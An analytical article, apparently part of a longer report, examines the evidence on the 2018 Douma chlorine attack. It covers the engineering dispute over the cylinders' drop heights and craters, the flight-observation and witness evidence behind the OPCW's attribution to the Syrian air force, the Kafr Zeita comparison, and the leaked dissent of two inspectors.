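4. The cylinder might have hit the wall above first and slowed down, but it lacked the damage that such a blow would cause, and the second impact would not then have made this crater.
5. The crater looked more like the work of a mortar shell or rocket. Henderson cited the bent bars, flaking concrete, fragment marks, scorching underneath and a similar crater on a nearby roof.
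6. The hole was therefore probably there already.

His argument for Location 4 was mainly about geometry:

1. The deformed cylinder could not have passed through the hole with its valve intact and its fins bent as they were.
2. Its damage suited a flat impact on a horizontal surface, not passage through a hole.
3. No set of circumstances that fitted the scene would have made it bounce sideways onto the bed.
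4. It was so rusty that it was probably old and already damaged, and an aircrew would be unlikely to use such a cylinder.

LobeLog's *Did Assad Really Use Chemical Weapons in Douma?* quotes Henderson's cautious conclusion that he could not be certain the cylinders had come from an aircraft, and that there was a "higher probability" that they had been placed by hand.

The rust argument is wrong. A photograph from 9 April 2018 shows the Location 4 cylinder without corrosion. Photographs from 25 April that year and from November 2020 show it increasingly corroded, as expected of bare steel exposed to chlorine and moisture.

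Bellingcat also objected that Henderson never examined how likely manual placement was, and that making one scenario less likely does not necessarily make the other more likely. The first criticism is good, but the second is too strong, because if the cylinders were either dropped or placed, evidence against one is evidence for the other. How much that evidence should change anyone's view still depends on how hard it would have been to place the cylinders, which Henderson left out.

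### From damage to speed, and from speed to height

Henderson assumed a drop height, calculated the damage it would cause and found that it did not match the observed damage. The FFM's experts instead started from the observed damage and worked out which impact speeds could have caused it. When Russia complained that the FFM had not said what drop height it used, the OPCW (2019) answered that its modelling did not rely on an assumed height.

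The experts came from three countries and used different methods, but the OPCW has published neither their names nor their reports. Russia had good reason to complain about this. The FFM described the three studies as complementary, and readers learned only from the IIT's summary four years later that the experts had disagreed about the drop height at Location 2. They did agree that the cylinder had made the crater.

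The IIT hired two experts who had not worked on Douma, one in terminal ballistics (what happens when a projectile hits its target) and one in missile trajectories. It also used finite-element models, which divide an object into many small pieces and calculate how each one deforms. For Location 2, the ballistics expert found that about 30 metres per second would be enough for a cylinder to break through the terrace if it hit vertically. Reproducing the actual crater took 55 metres per second, with the nose pointing down at 45 degrees. For Location 4, where the long hole and the flattened cylinder suggested a nearly horizontal landing, the minimum speed was 50 to 60 metres per second, or 72 if the concrete was stronger than assumed.

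A formula relates these speeds to heights. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from height *h* lands at a speed of v = √(2gh), where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. For 175 metres, that is √(2 × 9.81 × 175), or about 59 metres per second.

| Drop height | Speed at impact, ignoring air resistance | Where the height comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 m | 18 m/s | Tallest building next to Location 4 |
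| 140 m | 52 m/s | IIT's minimum for Location 4 |
| 175 m | 59 m/s | IIT's estimate for Location 2, if the cylinder hit the terrace directly |
| 500 m | 99 m/s | Henderson's minimum |
| 2,000 m | 198 m/s | Usual flying height, according to Syria and Russia |

Air resistance makes the real speeds somewhat lower. In the IIT's model, a cylinder dropped from 175 metres hits at about 55 metres per second, and one dropped from 1,000 metres hits at about 125, compared with 140 from the formula.

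The table shows why Henderson's first premise determines his conclusion about Location 2. The energy of a falling object is proportional to the height of the fall, so a cylinder dropped from 500 metres hits with nearly three times the energy of one dropped from 175 metres. Henderson's simulated cylinder went through a floor that had stopped the real one. This implies that the real cylinder was moving more slowly, as his own lower-speed simulation also suggested. The IIT's experts pointed out that he could have concluded at most that any drop came from below 500 metres.

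The 500-metre premise matters less at Location 4. The IIT's speeds there are minimums, and its upper limit is about 1,000 metres, because a faster cylinder would also have damaged the bedroom floor. Henderson's case for Location 4 depends instead on the size of the hole and the bounce.

The same arithmetic rules out the version of the staging hypothesis in which someone pushed a cylinder off a neighbouring building. The only higher building close enough to Location 4 stood 14 to 16 metres above it, and a cylinder falling 16 metres has about an eighth of the energy needed to break the roof. The IIT also had replica cylinders dropped from 16 metres onto replica roofs, and the concrete held when they landed flat. Location 2 had no higher building next to it. This is the firmest result in the engineering dispute because the experiment, the computer model and a basic physics calculation all support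 it.

### How low would a helicopter fly?

The OPCW says that Henderson gave no justification for his minimum of 500 metres, but Bellingcat accepts that helicopters in Syria usually flew higher than that because people on the ground shot at them. Syria's representative at the OPCW, Atieh (2023), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh*, put the normal height at more than 2,000 metres. Russia had argued in 2019 that a helicopter at 200 metres over a combat zone would inevitably be shot down. It calculated that a cylinder dropped from 2,000 metres would hit the roof at about 200 metres per second, destroy it and be heavily damaged.

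Russia's calculation is roughly right, apart from the missing air resistance, but it has the same weakness as Henderson's. It shows that nobody dropped these cylinders from 2,000 metres, but someone could still have dropped them from 200. A general rule about tactics is limited evidence of what one crew did on one evening, particularly when the rule comes from the accused state and its ally.

Still, the low flight is the most surprising part of the IIT's account. The fighters in Douma had heavy weapons, and Jaysh al-Islam had once captured an Osa anti-aircraft missile system. The IIT understood that the system was no longer in use, and Atieh fairly asked how the IIT knew. Bellingcat suggests that flying low at night can make a helicopter harder to target, and the attack took place around nightfall, between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight observers recorded helicopters over the city at that time,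 but the IIT inferred their height from the damage.

Even if Henderson was right about the 500 metres, a drop remains possible. The IIT could not tell whether the cylinder at Location 2 hit the terrace directly or struck the wall above it first. If it struck the wall, it would have lost an unknown amount of speed and could have fallen from much higher than 175 metres. The FFM's experts used a wall strike to explain why the cylinder did not go all the way through the terrace, and the broken corner above the terrace supports their explanation. Henderson considered the idea and rejected it, but Bellingcat could not tell from his paper whether he had simulated it. At Location 4, a fall from 500 metres would produce a speed within the IIT's range, although a cylinder with fins becomes less likely to land flat the further it falls.

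The uncertainty about the wall also affects the IIT's figure of 175 metres for Location 2. That figure, which fits Location 4 well, holds only if the cylinder missed the wall.

### A shell hole at Location 2?

Russia developed Henderson's fifth premise into a full alternative explanation. In its comments to the OPCW, it attributed the crater to a 120-millimetre mortar or artillery shell. Russia cited soot around the hole, broken reinforcing bars, fragment marks on the terrace walls and similar holes in neighbouring roofs. Syria and Russia also pointed to traces of TNT in samples from the two buildings.

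The TNT proves little, because the laboratories found it in 20 of the 33 environmental samples they analysed, including a scarf and a stuffed toy, as one would expect after weeks of bombardment. The soot also has a plausible explanation. A witness told the FFM that someone had lit a fire in the room below after the attack, believing it would remove the chemical, and the inspectors saw ashes there.

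The dispute over fragment marks is harder to resolve, because the two sides describe the same walls differently. The FFM considered an explosion unlikely because it did not find the fragmentation an explosion leaves. Atieh said traces of shrapnel were visible on the walls. Even Henderson called the fragmentation pattern "unusually elevated, but possible". The IIT's ballistics expert agreed with the FFM. The best evidence for a shell is the nearby crater, which the FFM photographed but did not explain. It shows that something other than this cylinder made such holes in the neighbourhood.

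The best evidence against a shell having made the hole is a grid pattern in the paint on the cylinder's side, which matches the wire mesh on the terrace. Both the FFM and the IIT concluded that the cylinder had hit the mesh with little sideways sliding. If people had carried the cylinder out and laid it beside an old hole, there would be no obvious reason for it to have that mark. The pattern is strong evidence but not proof, because the FFM did not know whether the mesh still covered the terrace that evening.

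Henderson also doubted that the frame on the terrace had ever held the cylinder. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images and 3D models, worked with Bellingcat to compare his claims with the FFM's. According to Bellingcat, the reconstructed frame fitted the cylinder and was almost identical to the one at Location 4. Bellingcat adds that the tension of the steel bands holds such frames on the cylinder, so the absence of weld or bolt marks is little evidence that the frame never held it.

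### Did the cylinder fit through the hole at Location 4?

The IIT estimated that the cylinder and frame were 1.5 centimetres longer than the hole. This difference is not a serious problem, because it is less than one per cent and the impact bent the fins and tore the tail of the frame. The IIT estimated that the damaged assembly was about 150 centimetres long, with enough room for the valve behind the front plate.

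Henderson illustrated his claim by laying an image of the cylinder over the hole. Bellingcat measured the image and found the cylinder about 8 centimetres too long for the FFM's recorded dimensions. It also objected that he should have used the cylinder's shape on arrival, not its shape after the damage.

Russia made the opposite complaint, that the hole was too wide. At 105 centimetres, it was three times as wide as the cylinder. The frame accounts for much of this, because its fins spanned 75 centimetres. Concrete also breaks away beyond the edge of whatever hits it. A finned object landing on its side would leave about this kind of hole, slightly short and rather wide.

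The flat landing needs an explanation, because fins are supposed to bring the nose down. The trajectory expert looked for one by simulating almost 80,000 falls, varying the height, the helicopter's speed, and the cylinder's angle and rotation at release. A cylinder pushed tail-first out of the back of a helicopter swings back and forth as it falls, and from a low height it may still be swinging when it lands. In one pair of simulations from 175 metres, a cylinder released at an angle of 101 degrees landed flat, while one released at 105 degrees landed nose-down.

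This explains how two similar cylinders from the same helicopter could have landed so differently. It also makes a match between simulation and landing weak evidence, because a model in which four degrees make the difference between a flat and a nose-down landing can reproduce almost any landing. The model worked in only two dimensions, left out the light wind and used estimates of the cylinders' shape and weight. These simplifications affect the landing angle far more than the speed, which depends mostly on the height of the drop. The IIT found that even halving the amount of chlorine would not have made the cylinder unstable. The minimum heights are therefore more reliable than the reconstruction of how each cylinder turned in the air.

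### The bounce onto the bed

The bounce is the weakest part of the case for a drop. The hole was near the south-western corner of the bedroom, but the cylinder ended up on a bed about three metres away, pointing in the opposite direction from when it landed on the roof.

According to the IIT, the cylinder lost most of its speed in the roof, turned partly over, hit the floor, bounced and kept turning. A spin around its long axis may have sent it diagonally across the room. As evidence, the IIT cites a wardrobe that was damaged at the top but not on its side, so the cylinder had apparently not slid into it, and damage to a shower unit that parts of the frame could have caused. The ballistics expert considered the bounce possible, as had one of the FFM's experts.

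The cylinder would have had enough energy to bounce onto the bed. Even if the roof had stopped it completely, it would have hit the floor three metres below at 7 or 8 metres per second. To land on the bed, it would have needed a low bounce and a sideways speed of perhaps 4 or 5 metres per second.

The cylinder's direction is harder to explain. The IIT inferred from the undamaged water tank that the cylinder was moving slowly from east to west when it hit the roof. But the hole was near the western side of the room, and the bed was to the east of it. If both are right, the cylinder's forward motion cannot have carried it to the bed, so the impact must have thrown it backwards. This can happen when a long object lands on one end, but the IIT published no calculation of it. The FFM had published a drawing of a possible path through the room and a graph of the cylinder's remaining speed after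 breaking the roof, but not the calculations behind the path.

Robinson makes this point well in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, the main reply from Henderson's supporters to the IIT's engineering analysis. Robinson belongs to the Berlin Group 21, a small group of critics that includes José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General. Robinson also argues that the bounce would have flattened the fins completely. This is less convincing, since the fins did bend and the frame did tear, and the article doesn't calculate how much more damage to expect.

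Syria also pointed out in 2019 that glassware beside the bed had survived. The OPCW replied that the FFM had documented the damage to the bed, the cylinder and the frame, but it did not mention the glass, as it should have. Unbroken glass next to a heavy cylinder that has just fallen through a roof is odd, though not impossible if the cylinder landed on the mattress slowly.

Staging does not explain the cylinder's position any better. People who wanted it to look as if the cylinder had come through the roof would have had good reason to leave it under the hole. Putting it on a bed across the room would have raised the question that Henderson asked.

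### The missing comparison of dents

Robinson's more important objection concerns damage to the cylinders. If a cylinder broke reinforced concrete, the steel bars should have dented it. Henderson's simulation predicted obvious dents in the nose of the Location 2 cylinder, but photographs show only slight damage. Robinson argues that the OPCW has never shown a simulation in which a cylinder makes such a hole and ends up looking like the real one.

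Some of this is overstated. The IIT studied how the cylinders interacted with the roofs, using both models and drop tests, although Robinson denies it. The FFM published images of simulated damage, including a comparison of a modelled cylinder with the real one from Location 4. Robinson suggests that the FFM chose unclear images because its simulations had failed to reproduce the light damage, but this is a guess that no document supports.

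Nevertheless, the central complaint is right. The FFM's images show no dent depths, and the nose of the cylinder is not visible in the one for the terrace floor. The IIT's chapter on the impacts gives speeds, angles and hole sizes, but no predicted dents to compare with the photographs. It also doesn't report how much the replica cylinder deformed in the 16-metre drop tests, although finding this out was one purpose of the tests. The IIT describes no test at the speed it believes the cylinders reached. Investigators could have dropped a few replicas from a helicopter at 150 metres onto a concrete slab at a test range, and photographs of the results would have answered critics better than simulated trajectories.

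Even with this gap, Henderson's simulated dents are not a good prediction. To the extent that his simulations started from 500 metres, they would exaggerate the damage from a shorter fall, for the same reason they exaggerated the damage to the terrace. No one has published how deep the dents should be at 55 metres per second, and Robinson is wrong to treat that missing evidence as proof that people placed the cylinders by hand.

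### What manual placement would have required

Anyone staging the scenes would have had to work in a crowded city under heavy shelling, carrying a load of up to 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs in two buildings and, at Location 2, getting it through a narrow door or a small window. They would have had to find roofs with suitable holes or make the holes themselves, and the IIT found that the inward bend of the bars did not fit the use of crowbars or similar tools. They would also have had to damage each cylinder in the right way, breaking the valve and leaving mesh marks on one, and flattening a side and tearing the frame of the other.

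Staging would have been possible. People can carry heavy objects upstairs, and an empty cylinder weighs much less than a full one, although stagers using empty cylinders would have needed another source for the gas. The IIT also relies on having found no witness or image of anyone doing this, but that is weaker evidence because an armed group controlled the city. The mesh marks and the flattened side are harder to explain if the cylinders were placed. Stagers could have used cylinders already damaged in earlier attacks, but they would have had to find two whose damage happened to match these two roofs.

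The engineering evidence therefore favours a drop at both buildings. The case is clearer at Location 2, where Henderson's argument rests on an assumed height, than at Location 4, where the cylinder's path from the hole to the bed is plausible but unproven.

### The loss of the cylinders

The best way to settle the argument about the dents would have been to examine the cylinders again. On 26 April 2018 the OPCW asked Syria to move them to a safe store where inspectors could seal them. Syria refused, saying it needed them for a criminal investigation. Inspectors tagged and sealed them on 4 June, and an OPCW team photographed the Location 4 cylinder in November 2020. In July 2021 Syria reported that both cylinders had been destroyed.

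The inspectors' photographs and measurements survive, so other engineers could still repeat the calculations of speed and height. But nobody can now scan the dents in three dimensions and compare them with the spacing of the bars in the concrete, cut into the steel to see how the metal deformed, or check the scratches for concrete and traces of the wire mesh. These tests might have shown whether each cylinder had hit the roof where it lay or had been damaged elsewhere.

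Syria had custody of the cylinders for three years and could have invited independent engineers to do this work. In March 2023, nearly two years after reporting that they had been destroyed, it told the OPCW's Executive Council that it would submit its own engineering study.

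## Witnesses, flight data and state records: who carried out the attacks?

The armed groups in Douma had no aircraft, so if a helicopter dropped the cylinders, they cannot have done it. The engineering evidence therefore goes a long way towards establishing who was responsible, but it cannot show whose helicopter it was. To identify the operator, the IIT used reports from people who watched aircraft, satellite images of airbases, and accounts from former pilots and other insiders. It had no flight records from the Syrian or Russian air forces, which it found were the only ones flying over the city.

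### How the IIT identified the air force

In its Douma report, the OPCW set out reasoning that comes down to four steps:

1. The damage at both buildings pointed to a low horizontal speed, which rules out an aeroplane. The Mi-8/17, a family of Soviet-designed transport helicopters, can carry two cylinders of this size, and crews sometimes remove its rear doors, which lets them push cargo out of the back.
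2. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Observers recorded at least five Mi-8/17s circling over Douma in that half hour.
3. Seven airbases lay within range. Observers saw activity at only two of them that day, and only at Dumayr, 32 kilometres from Douma, between 19:00 and 20:00.
4. Both Syria and Russia flew Mi-8/17s in the country, but the IIT had received no "conclusive information" that anyone other than the Syrian air force was flying the ones over Douma.

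The first three steps point to a helicopter from Dumayr. Only the fourth attributes it to Syria rather than Russia, and that step rests partly on a lack of evidence.

### Do the flight times fit?

At its top speed of 250 kilometres per hour, an Mi-8/17 covers 32 kilometres in 7 minutes and 41 seconds. Witnesses and other sources told the IIT that the trip usually took 8 to 15 minutes. The IIT did not pair individual take-offs with individual sightings, but anyone can do so from the times it published:

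| Take-off from Dumayr | Expected over Douma | Seen over Douma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19:00 (two helicopters) | 19:08 to 19:15 | 19:10 (one helicopter) |
| 19:09 | 19:17 to 19:24 | 19:22 |
| 19:16 | 19:24 to 19:31 | 19:26 |
| 19:23 | 19:31 to 19:38 | 19:38 (two helicopters) |

The fit is good but not perfect. One helicopter is missing at 19:10 and there is one too many at 19:38. Since the helicopters circled over the city, a single helicopter may explain both discrepancies.

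This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Helicopters took off from Dumayr about 90 times on 7 April, the highest daily number in the period the IIT studied, compared with 28 the day before, so a false report of an attack would often have coincided with a real helicopter. The gap before the attack is more informative, because observers recorded no helicopters over Douma between 17:40 and 19:04. If witnesses had put the attack at, say, 18:30, their accounts would have conflicted with the data. Even this is not decisive, because anyone staging an attack could have waited until they heard helicopters.

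The IIT also made small errors in its account. It states that no helicopter left Dumayr between 17:40 and 19:04, but then lists two take-offs at 19:00. In one passage it places Dumayr south-east of Douma, although its coordinates put the base almost due east. A few minutes' difference between observers' clocks could explain the first error. Neither error changes the conclusion, but hostile readers look for mistakes like these.

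A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the data. The IIT calls it "flight observation data" and mentions spotters among its sources, but does not say who collected it. Spotters watched aircraft leave the bases and warned people to take shelter. They mostly served opposition areas, so they were not neutral, but they had a strong reason to be accurate because a wrong warning could get people killed. Hiding their identities was sensible while Assad ruled. The IIT could still have published the full log of times without names and said which bases the observers could see. Without that information, nobody can tell whether no aircraft left the other five bases or nobody was watching them.

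### Syrian or Russian?

The IIT did have positive evidence that the crew was Syrian. It received information that the Syrian air force had assigned seven Mi-8/17s to the Tiger Forces, an elite unit under Brigadier-General Souheil al-Hassan that helped lead the assault on eastern Ghouta. The helicopters probably came from the 63rd Helicopter Brigade, normally based at Hama. The Tiger Forces arrived at Dumayr on 18 February 2018, and a satellite image from the same day shows two Mi-8/17s on a part of the airfield where they had not been before. Former pilots and military analysts said that the Syrian air force had modified such helicopters to drop improvised weapons. The IIT had already concluded that Syrian Mi-8/17s dropped similar chlorine cylinders on Ltamenah and Saraqib.

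Russian forces were also at Dumayr, according to what the IIT called credible information from several sources, so a take-off from there does not by itself show that the crew was Syrian. The IIT counted at least 11 different Mi-8/17s leaving the base between 25 March and 11 April, but it had information about only seven assigned to the Tiger Forces. The others may well have been Syrian, since the air force had more than one squadron, but the IIT does not explain the difference in its chapter on where the cylinders came from.

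This uncertainty does not support the staging hypothesis. If the IIT was wrong about the crew, the alternative is that Russia dropped the cylinders, which neither government has suggested. Syria and Russia could have cleared up the matter by releasing their flight logs, but neither supplied official flight data. The IIT asked Syria for any concrete information in December 2021 and received no answer. It asked Russia in January 2022, and Russia replied that the team had no legal basis for its work.

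The shared base also gave Russia a reason of its own to contest the findings. If a Syrian helicopter carrying chlorine took off from Dumayr, people would ask what the Russians stationed there knew. The IIT reported that it had no information indicating any state other than Syria was involved.

### Who gave the order?

At least two sources told the IIT that Syrian officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine munitions early that evening. The sources said that al-Hassan requested the munitions, the head of Air Force Intelligence passed on the request, and one of his officers arranged the delivery and loading. This would be the most incriminating evidence in the case, but the IIT could not corroborate it and did not rely on it.

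The team treated a radio intercept in the same way. Several sources, including governments, linked the attack to a helicopter with the call sign "Dika 427", and the IIT examined a purported transcript of its conversation with Dumayr. It could not tie the call sign to a particular flight, and the times of the conversation and the attack did not match. Satellite images showed buildings at Dumayr suitable for storing the equipment but did not confirm that chemical weapons were there.

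As a result, the IIT does not say who ordered the attack. It names the Syrian air force, the base and the unit in control, but does not say whether one or two helicopters carried the cylinders. Investigators bent on convicting the Syrian leadership would have had good reason to use the officers' conversation and the intercept, so the decision to leave them out makes the rest of the report more credible.

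Motive does little to show who carried out the attack. Syria and Russia argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless, since the government was already winning. But people who knew what was said in the surrender talks told the IIT that the pressure on civilians after the attack, together with warnings of heavier shelling, played a key part in Jaysh al-Islam's decision to give up the next morning. That is a plausible reason for the army to use chlorine. The armed groups also had a plausible reason to fake an attack, because they could hope for Western air strikes, which came a week later.

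### Witnesses under pressure

Witness evidence on Douma was hard to collect fairly. The IIT could not enter Syria, and it avoided approaching people who might be endangered by contact with investigators. Its 66 statements therefore probably came disproportionately from people who had left for opposition areas or gone abroad. Only five of the statements came from women, although women and girls made up 27 of the 43 dead. Some people who left Douma after the surrender said they had destroyed evidence or left it behind because they feared searches on the way out.

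The IIT also received reports, which it considered reliable, that doctors, nurses and rescuers had faced threats and coercion. It said it had not used these reports as evidence of who carried out the attack, which was right, since a government might silence witnesses for many reasons. But the reports affect how much weight to give to denials of the attack by people living under that government.

On 9 April 2018 the Russian military announced that its representatives had found no victims and no trace of chemical weapons in Douma. The most public denials came on 26 April, when Russia brought more than a dozen people from the city to The Hague to speak to diplomats and journalists. They included hospital workers and Hassan Diab, an 11-year-old boy who had appeared in a widely shared video of people being hosed down in the hospital. They said there had been no chemical attack. The OPCW had asked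 Russia to let the FFM interview them first and to wait until the mission had finished its work before holding the briefing. Russia went ahead anyway, and the United States, Britain, France and several other countries did not attend.

The Hague witnesses mainly described the hospital, where they said patients were suffering from smoke and dust and panic began when somebody shouted about chemicals. Much of this could be true without casting doubt on the attack. The IIT's toxicologist accepted that dust and smoke probably explained some of the milder cases. People in the emergency room could not see what was happening at Location 2, where the 43 people died, so the witnesses were better placed to cast doubt on the hospital video than on the deaths.

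After Assad fell in December 2024, medical workers who had treated casualties that night told Agence France-Presse that they had given investigators false accounts after Syrian security officials pressed them to deny the attack. This fits what the IIT had reported nearly two years earlier. The new statements also need some caution because the pressures have reversed, as the people now in power fought Assad and denying his crimes is now unpopular. The medics' accounts are a good reason to discount the earlier denials from government territory, but they add less to the case that a helicopter dropped the gas, which hospital staff were in no position to see.

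### Kafr Zeita: the first case with Syrian documents

The IIT had its first chance to check its methods against the Syrian state's own records when it investigated the attack on Kafr Zeita of 1 October 2016. A chlorine cylinder landed near a hospital built into a cave, and nobody died. The IIT began its investigation in March 2024, while Assad was still in power. The new authorities handed over documents in September 2025, three months before the investigation ended.

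Those documents included flight records from Hama Airbase for the day of the attack. They list no Mi-8/17 taking off at a time that would fit the attack, yet the OPCW concluded that the helicopter had come from Hama. OPCW experts thought that Syria might have left a chemical mission out of the official log, in keeping with its secrecy about such missions.

That explanation is reasonable, but it is also convenient. The IIT would have counted a logged flight as confirmation, so the absence of one must count at least slightly against the finding. How much depends on how often the air force left such missions out of its logs, and the IIT published no examples. The team had already concluded that a helicopter from Hama dropped chlorine on the Ltamenah hospital on 25 March 2017, so it could have checked the base's log for that day. If that log also lacks a matching flight, the explanation becomes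 more convincing, unless the Ltamenah finding is wrong too. If the log shows the flight, the explanation looks weaker.

The flight's absence from the documents is evidence that they are authentic. The new government had strong reason to want Assad's air force found guilty, so a forger working for it would have included the flight.

Another group of documents supported the IIT more directly, as they were consistent with its understanding that the air force had placed several of the Hama helicopters under the Tiger Forces, an arrangement it had already described in the Douma case. Even with access to Syrian papers, the team could not establish who ordered the attack. It also received recordings said to be of the pilot talking to Hama, but could not verify them.

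The two cases rest on quite different mixtures of evidence:

| | Douma | Kafr Zeita |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed flights | Take-offs and sightings, timed to the minute | No comprehensive data, as the local spotter network was new |
| Official flight records | None | Hama log, with no matching flight |
| How the IIT chose the base | Dumayr was the only one seen active at the time | Satellite images, at least five spotters, former pilots and military experts |
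| Witness statements | 66 | 53 |
| The cylinder | Syria reported it destroyed in 2021, along with the second one | In OPCW custody since April 2017 |
| IIT visit to the site | None | None |
| Person who gave the order | Not established | Not established |

The flight evidence is stronger for Douma than for Kafr Zeita. For Kafr Zeita, satellite images narrowed the helicopter's possible origin to four bases with Mi-8/17s, and the IIT relied on people's statements to choose Hama. However, 20 people who were there said they had seen or heard a helicopter, and the first warning on social media appeared at 19:17, within the period that witnesses gave for the attack.

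The physical evidence is much better for Kafr Zeita, because the cylinder survived. The IIT took 12 new samples from it, including two from the broken brass valve. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas strips out the zinc, leaving a red-brown copper surface that corrosion later covers. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show the red-brown colour, so the gas had passed through the valve recently. This rules out the possibility that somebody brought in a cylinder left over from a much earlier attack. A similar examination would have been valuable at Douma, where anyone staging an attack could have salvaged cylinders from several earlier ones.

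The IIT also argued that the Kafr Zeita cylinder was the first known to have a metal frame with three fins, a design that later became standard in attacks it attributed to the Syrian military. Somebody faking an attack would more likely have copied an existing weapon than invented the one Syria was about to adopt. This argument is fairly strong, but it does not apply to Douma, because by April 2018 the design was familiar and anyone could have copied it.

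Kafr Zeita lends the Douma case some support because it fits the same pattern, with the same type of helicopter, a very similar weapon and the same unit in control. That support is limited because the same team investigated both attacks with similar methods, so a mistake in its approach could affect both findings. The team's Kafr Zeita report also cited Douma as part of the pattern, so using Kafr Zeita to confirm Douma counts some of the same evidence twice. Earlier findings by the JIM, a separate body, provide a better check. The JIM blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks by helicopter, on Talmenes in April 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas on the same day in March 2015.

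The IIT's wording on whether the crew might have been Russian changed between the two reports. The IIT said it had no "conclusive" information that another air force was flying the helicopters over Douma, but in the Kafr Zeita report it said it had no such information at all. The difference may be a matter of drafting, or it may mean that somebody had offered the IIT inconclusive information about Russian helicopters over Douma, which the team should have explained.

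### What the old government's archives and sites have yielded

The OPCW has gained far more access to Syria since Assad fell than it had in the previous decade. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, reported in March that more than 100 sites were suspected of involvement in the old chemical programme. His staff had visited 20 of them and collected about 6,000 documents. In January, Syria had also handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages.

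In October Nidal Sheikhani, who heads the Syrian documentation centre, gave a figure of about 100,000 documents. That total probably includes some of these documents, though he did not explain how he had counted them. According to Jeles, Sheikhani said the documents cover how the programme made, stored and moved chemicals, what its staff did, and who ordered attacks. The records of who ordered attacks could matter a great deal for attribution, but so far only Sheikhani, and not the OPCW, has described them publicly.

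Evidence has sometimes disappeared even when inspectors had access. Experts from the old programme told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked Syria to keep them there. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that might have come from them. Syria promised an investigation. This was a different government from the one that had lost the Douma cylinders, and its officials took the inspectors to the scrapyard, but these cylinders were lost too. Arias did not say what they had held. If they were chlorine cylinders prepared for dropping from aircraft, they would have been the first found in the military's stores, and inspectors could have compared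 them with those from Douma.

OPCW teams found 42 aerial bombs in May 2026, the discovery that attracted the most attention, and verified their destruction in August. At a Security Council meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the US representative said the weapons awaiting destruction were empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to those used against Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Ghouta in 2013. Syria had also declared another production site and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

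A team made another discovery in November 2026. On 24 November, Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the OPCW's members that the team had identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

### Which of this bears on Douma?

The bombs and rockets belong to the sarin programme and have no direct connection to Douma, where the cylinders were industrial containers of chlorine. The discovery of the bombs and rockets shows that Assad's government hid chemical weapons from the OPCW while insisting that it had none, which makes its other denials less believable, including those about Douma. But the 42 bombs do not prove that the air force dropped two cylinders there on 7 April 2018.

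The documents might be linked to Douma, but the 100 suspected sites and the missing cylinders have no known link to it. The OPCW has published no Douma finding based on the documents, and its attribution of the attack still rests on the January 2023 report, which the IIT wrote without access to Syria. Sheikhani mentioned plans to work with the OPCW on an earlier attack in Damascus, without saying which one. Syria's representative told the Security Council that the country was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons, also without naming the attack. A trial could be useful even if it concerns another case, because defence lawyers would be able to challenge evidence that the IIT has kept confidential.

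Investigators could now interview hospital staff and neighbours in Douma without the old security services nearby. If they can find the graves, they could also identify the dead and look for injuries. After so many years, examining the remains would be unlikely to prove that chlorine killed them, but it would test the claim that rebels had murdered captives and arranged their bodies. Syria said in 2018 that it was keeping the cylinders for a criminal investigation. Investigators could ask for its file on them, which might show whether anyone ever examined the cylinders and who decided to destroy them.

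The most useful document would be Dumayr's flight log for 7 April 2018. It could show whether the five helicopters that took off between 19:00 and 19:23 belonged to the Syrian air force. It could also test the IIT's explanation at Kafr Zeita, because at Douma the log can be compared with the observers' timings. If the log listed Dumayr's ordinary bombing flights that evening but left out one that the observers had timed, the omission would be evidence that the air force wanted to hide that mission.

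## The leaked documents and the dissenting inspectors

OPCW staff argued about Douma for almost a year before the dispute became public. The argument began in June 2018 over the wording of the FFM's interim report and continued over Henderson's study of the cylinders. Nearly all the evidence comes from leaked emails and drafts, the two inspectors at the centre of the dispute, and the OPCW's inquiry into them, so none of the sources is neutral.

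The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to the two men as Inspector A and Inspector B. Inspector A is Henderson, a chemical engineer who had served in the artillery. Inspector B is Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist. Both joined the OPCW in its first years, became team leaders, left, and later came back at a lower grade. Henderson worked there for more than 11 years in all, and Whelan for more than 16.

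Whelan went to Damascus with the FFM in April 2018 and planned its scientific work from the OPCW's command post there. He never entered Douma, because he had not completed the training for field missions. Henderson, who was also working at the command post, went in several times.

### The rewriting of the interim report

Whelan wrote most of the first draft, which ran to more than 100 pages, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). Al-bab is the website of Brian Whitaker, who has spent years rebutting the staging hypothesis. In late June a much shorter version replaced the draft. Henderson described this in a written statement that Russia's UN ambassador, Nebenzia (2020), circulated in *Identical Letters from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*. He says a team member intercepted the new text and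 took it to the Chief of Cabinet, the senior aide in the Director-General's office, who said the changes had not come from that office. Henderson doesn't say who made the changes, but he recalls that Sami Barrek, the FFM's team leader, claimed the right to alter the text without the team's agreement.

The wording moved back and forth on the main points in dispute:

| | First draft | Edited draft | Interim report, 6 July 2018 | Final report, 1 March 2019 |
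| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | Six candidates, no choice among them | Chlorine or another chemical containing reactive chlorine | Various chlorinated organic chemicals | A chemical containing reactive chlorine, likely chlorine gas |
| Cylinders | Specialists needed to assess the damage | Likely source of the chlorine | Work continuing | Possible source of the chlorine |
| Symptoms | Three reasons to doubt that chlorine killed the victims | No discussion | No discussion of those doubts | An inhaled irritant or poison, not tied to a specific chemical |

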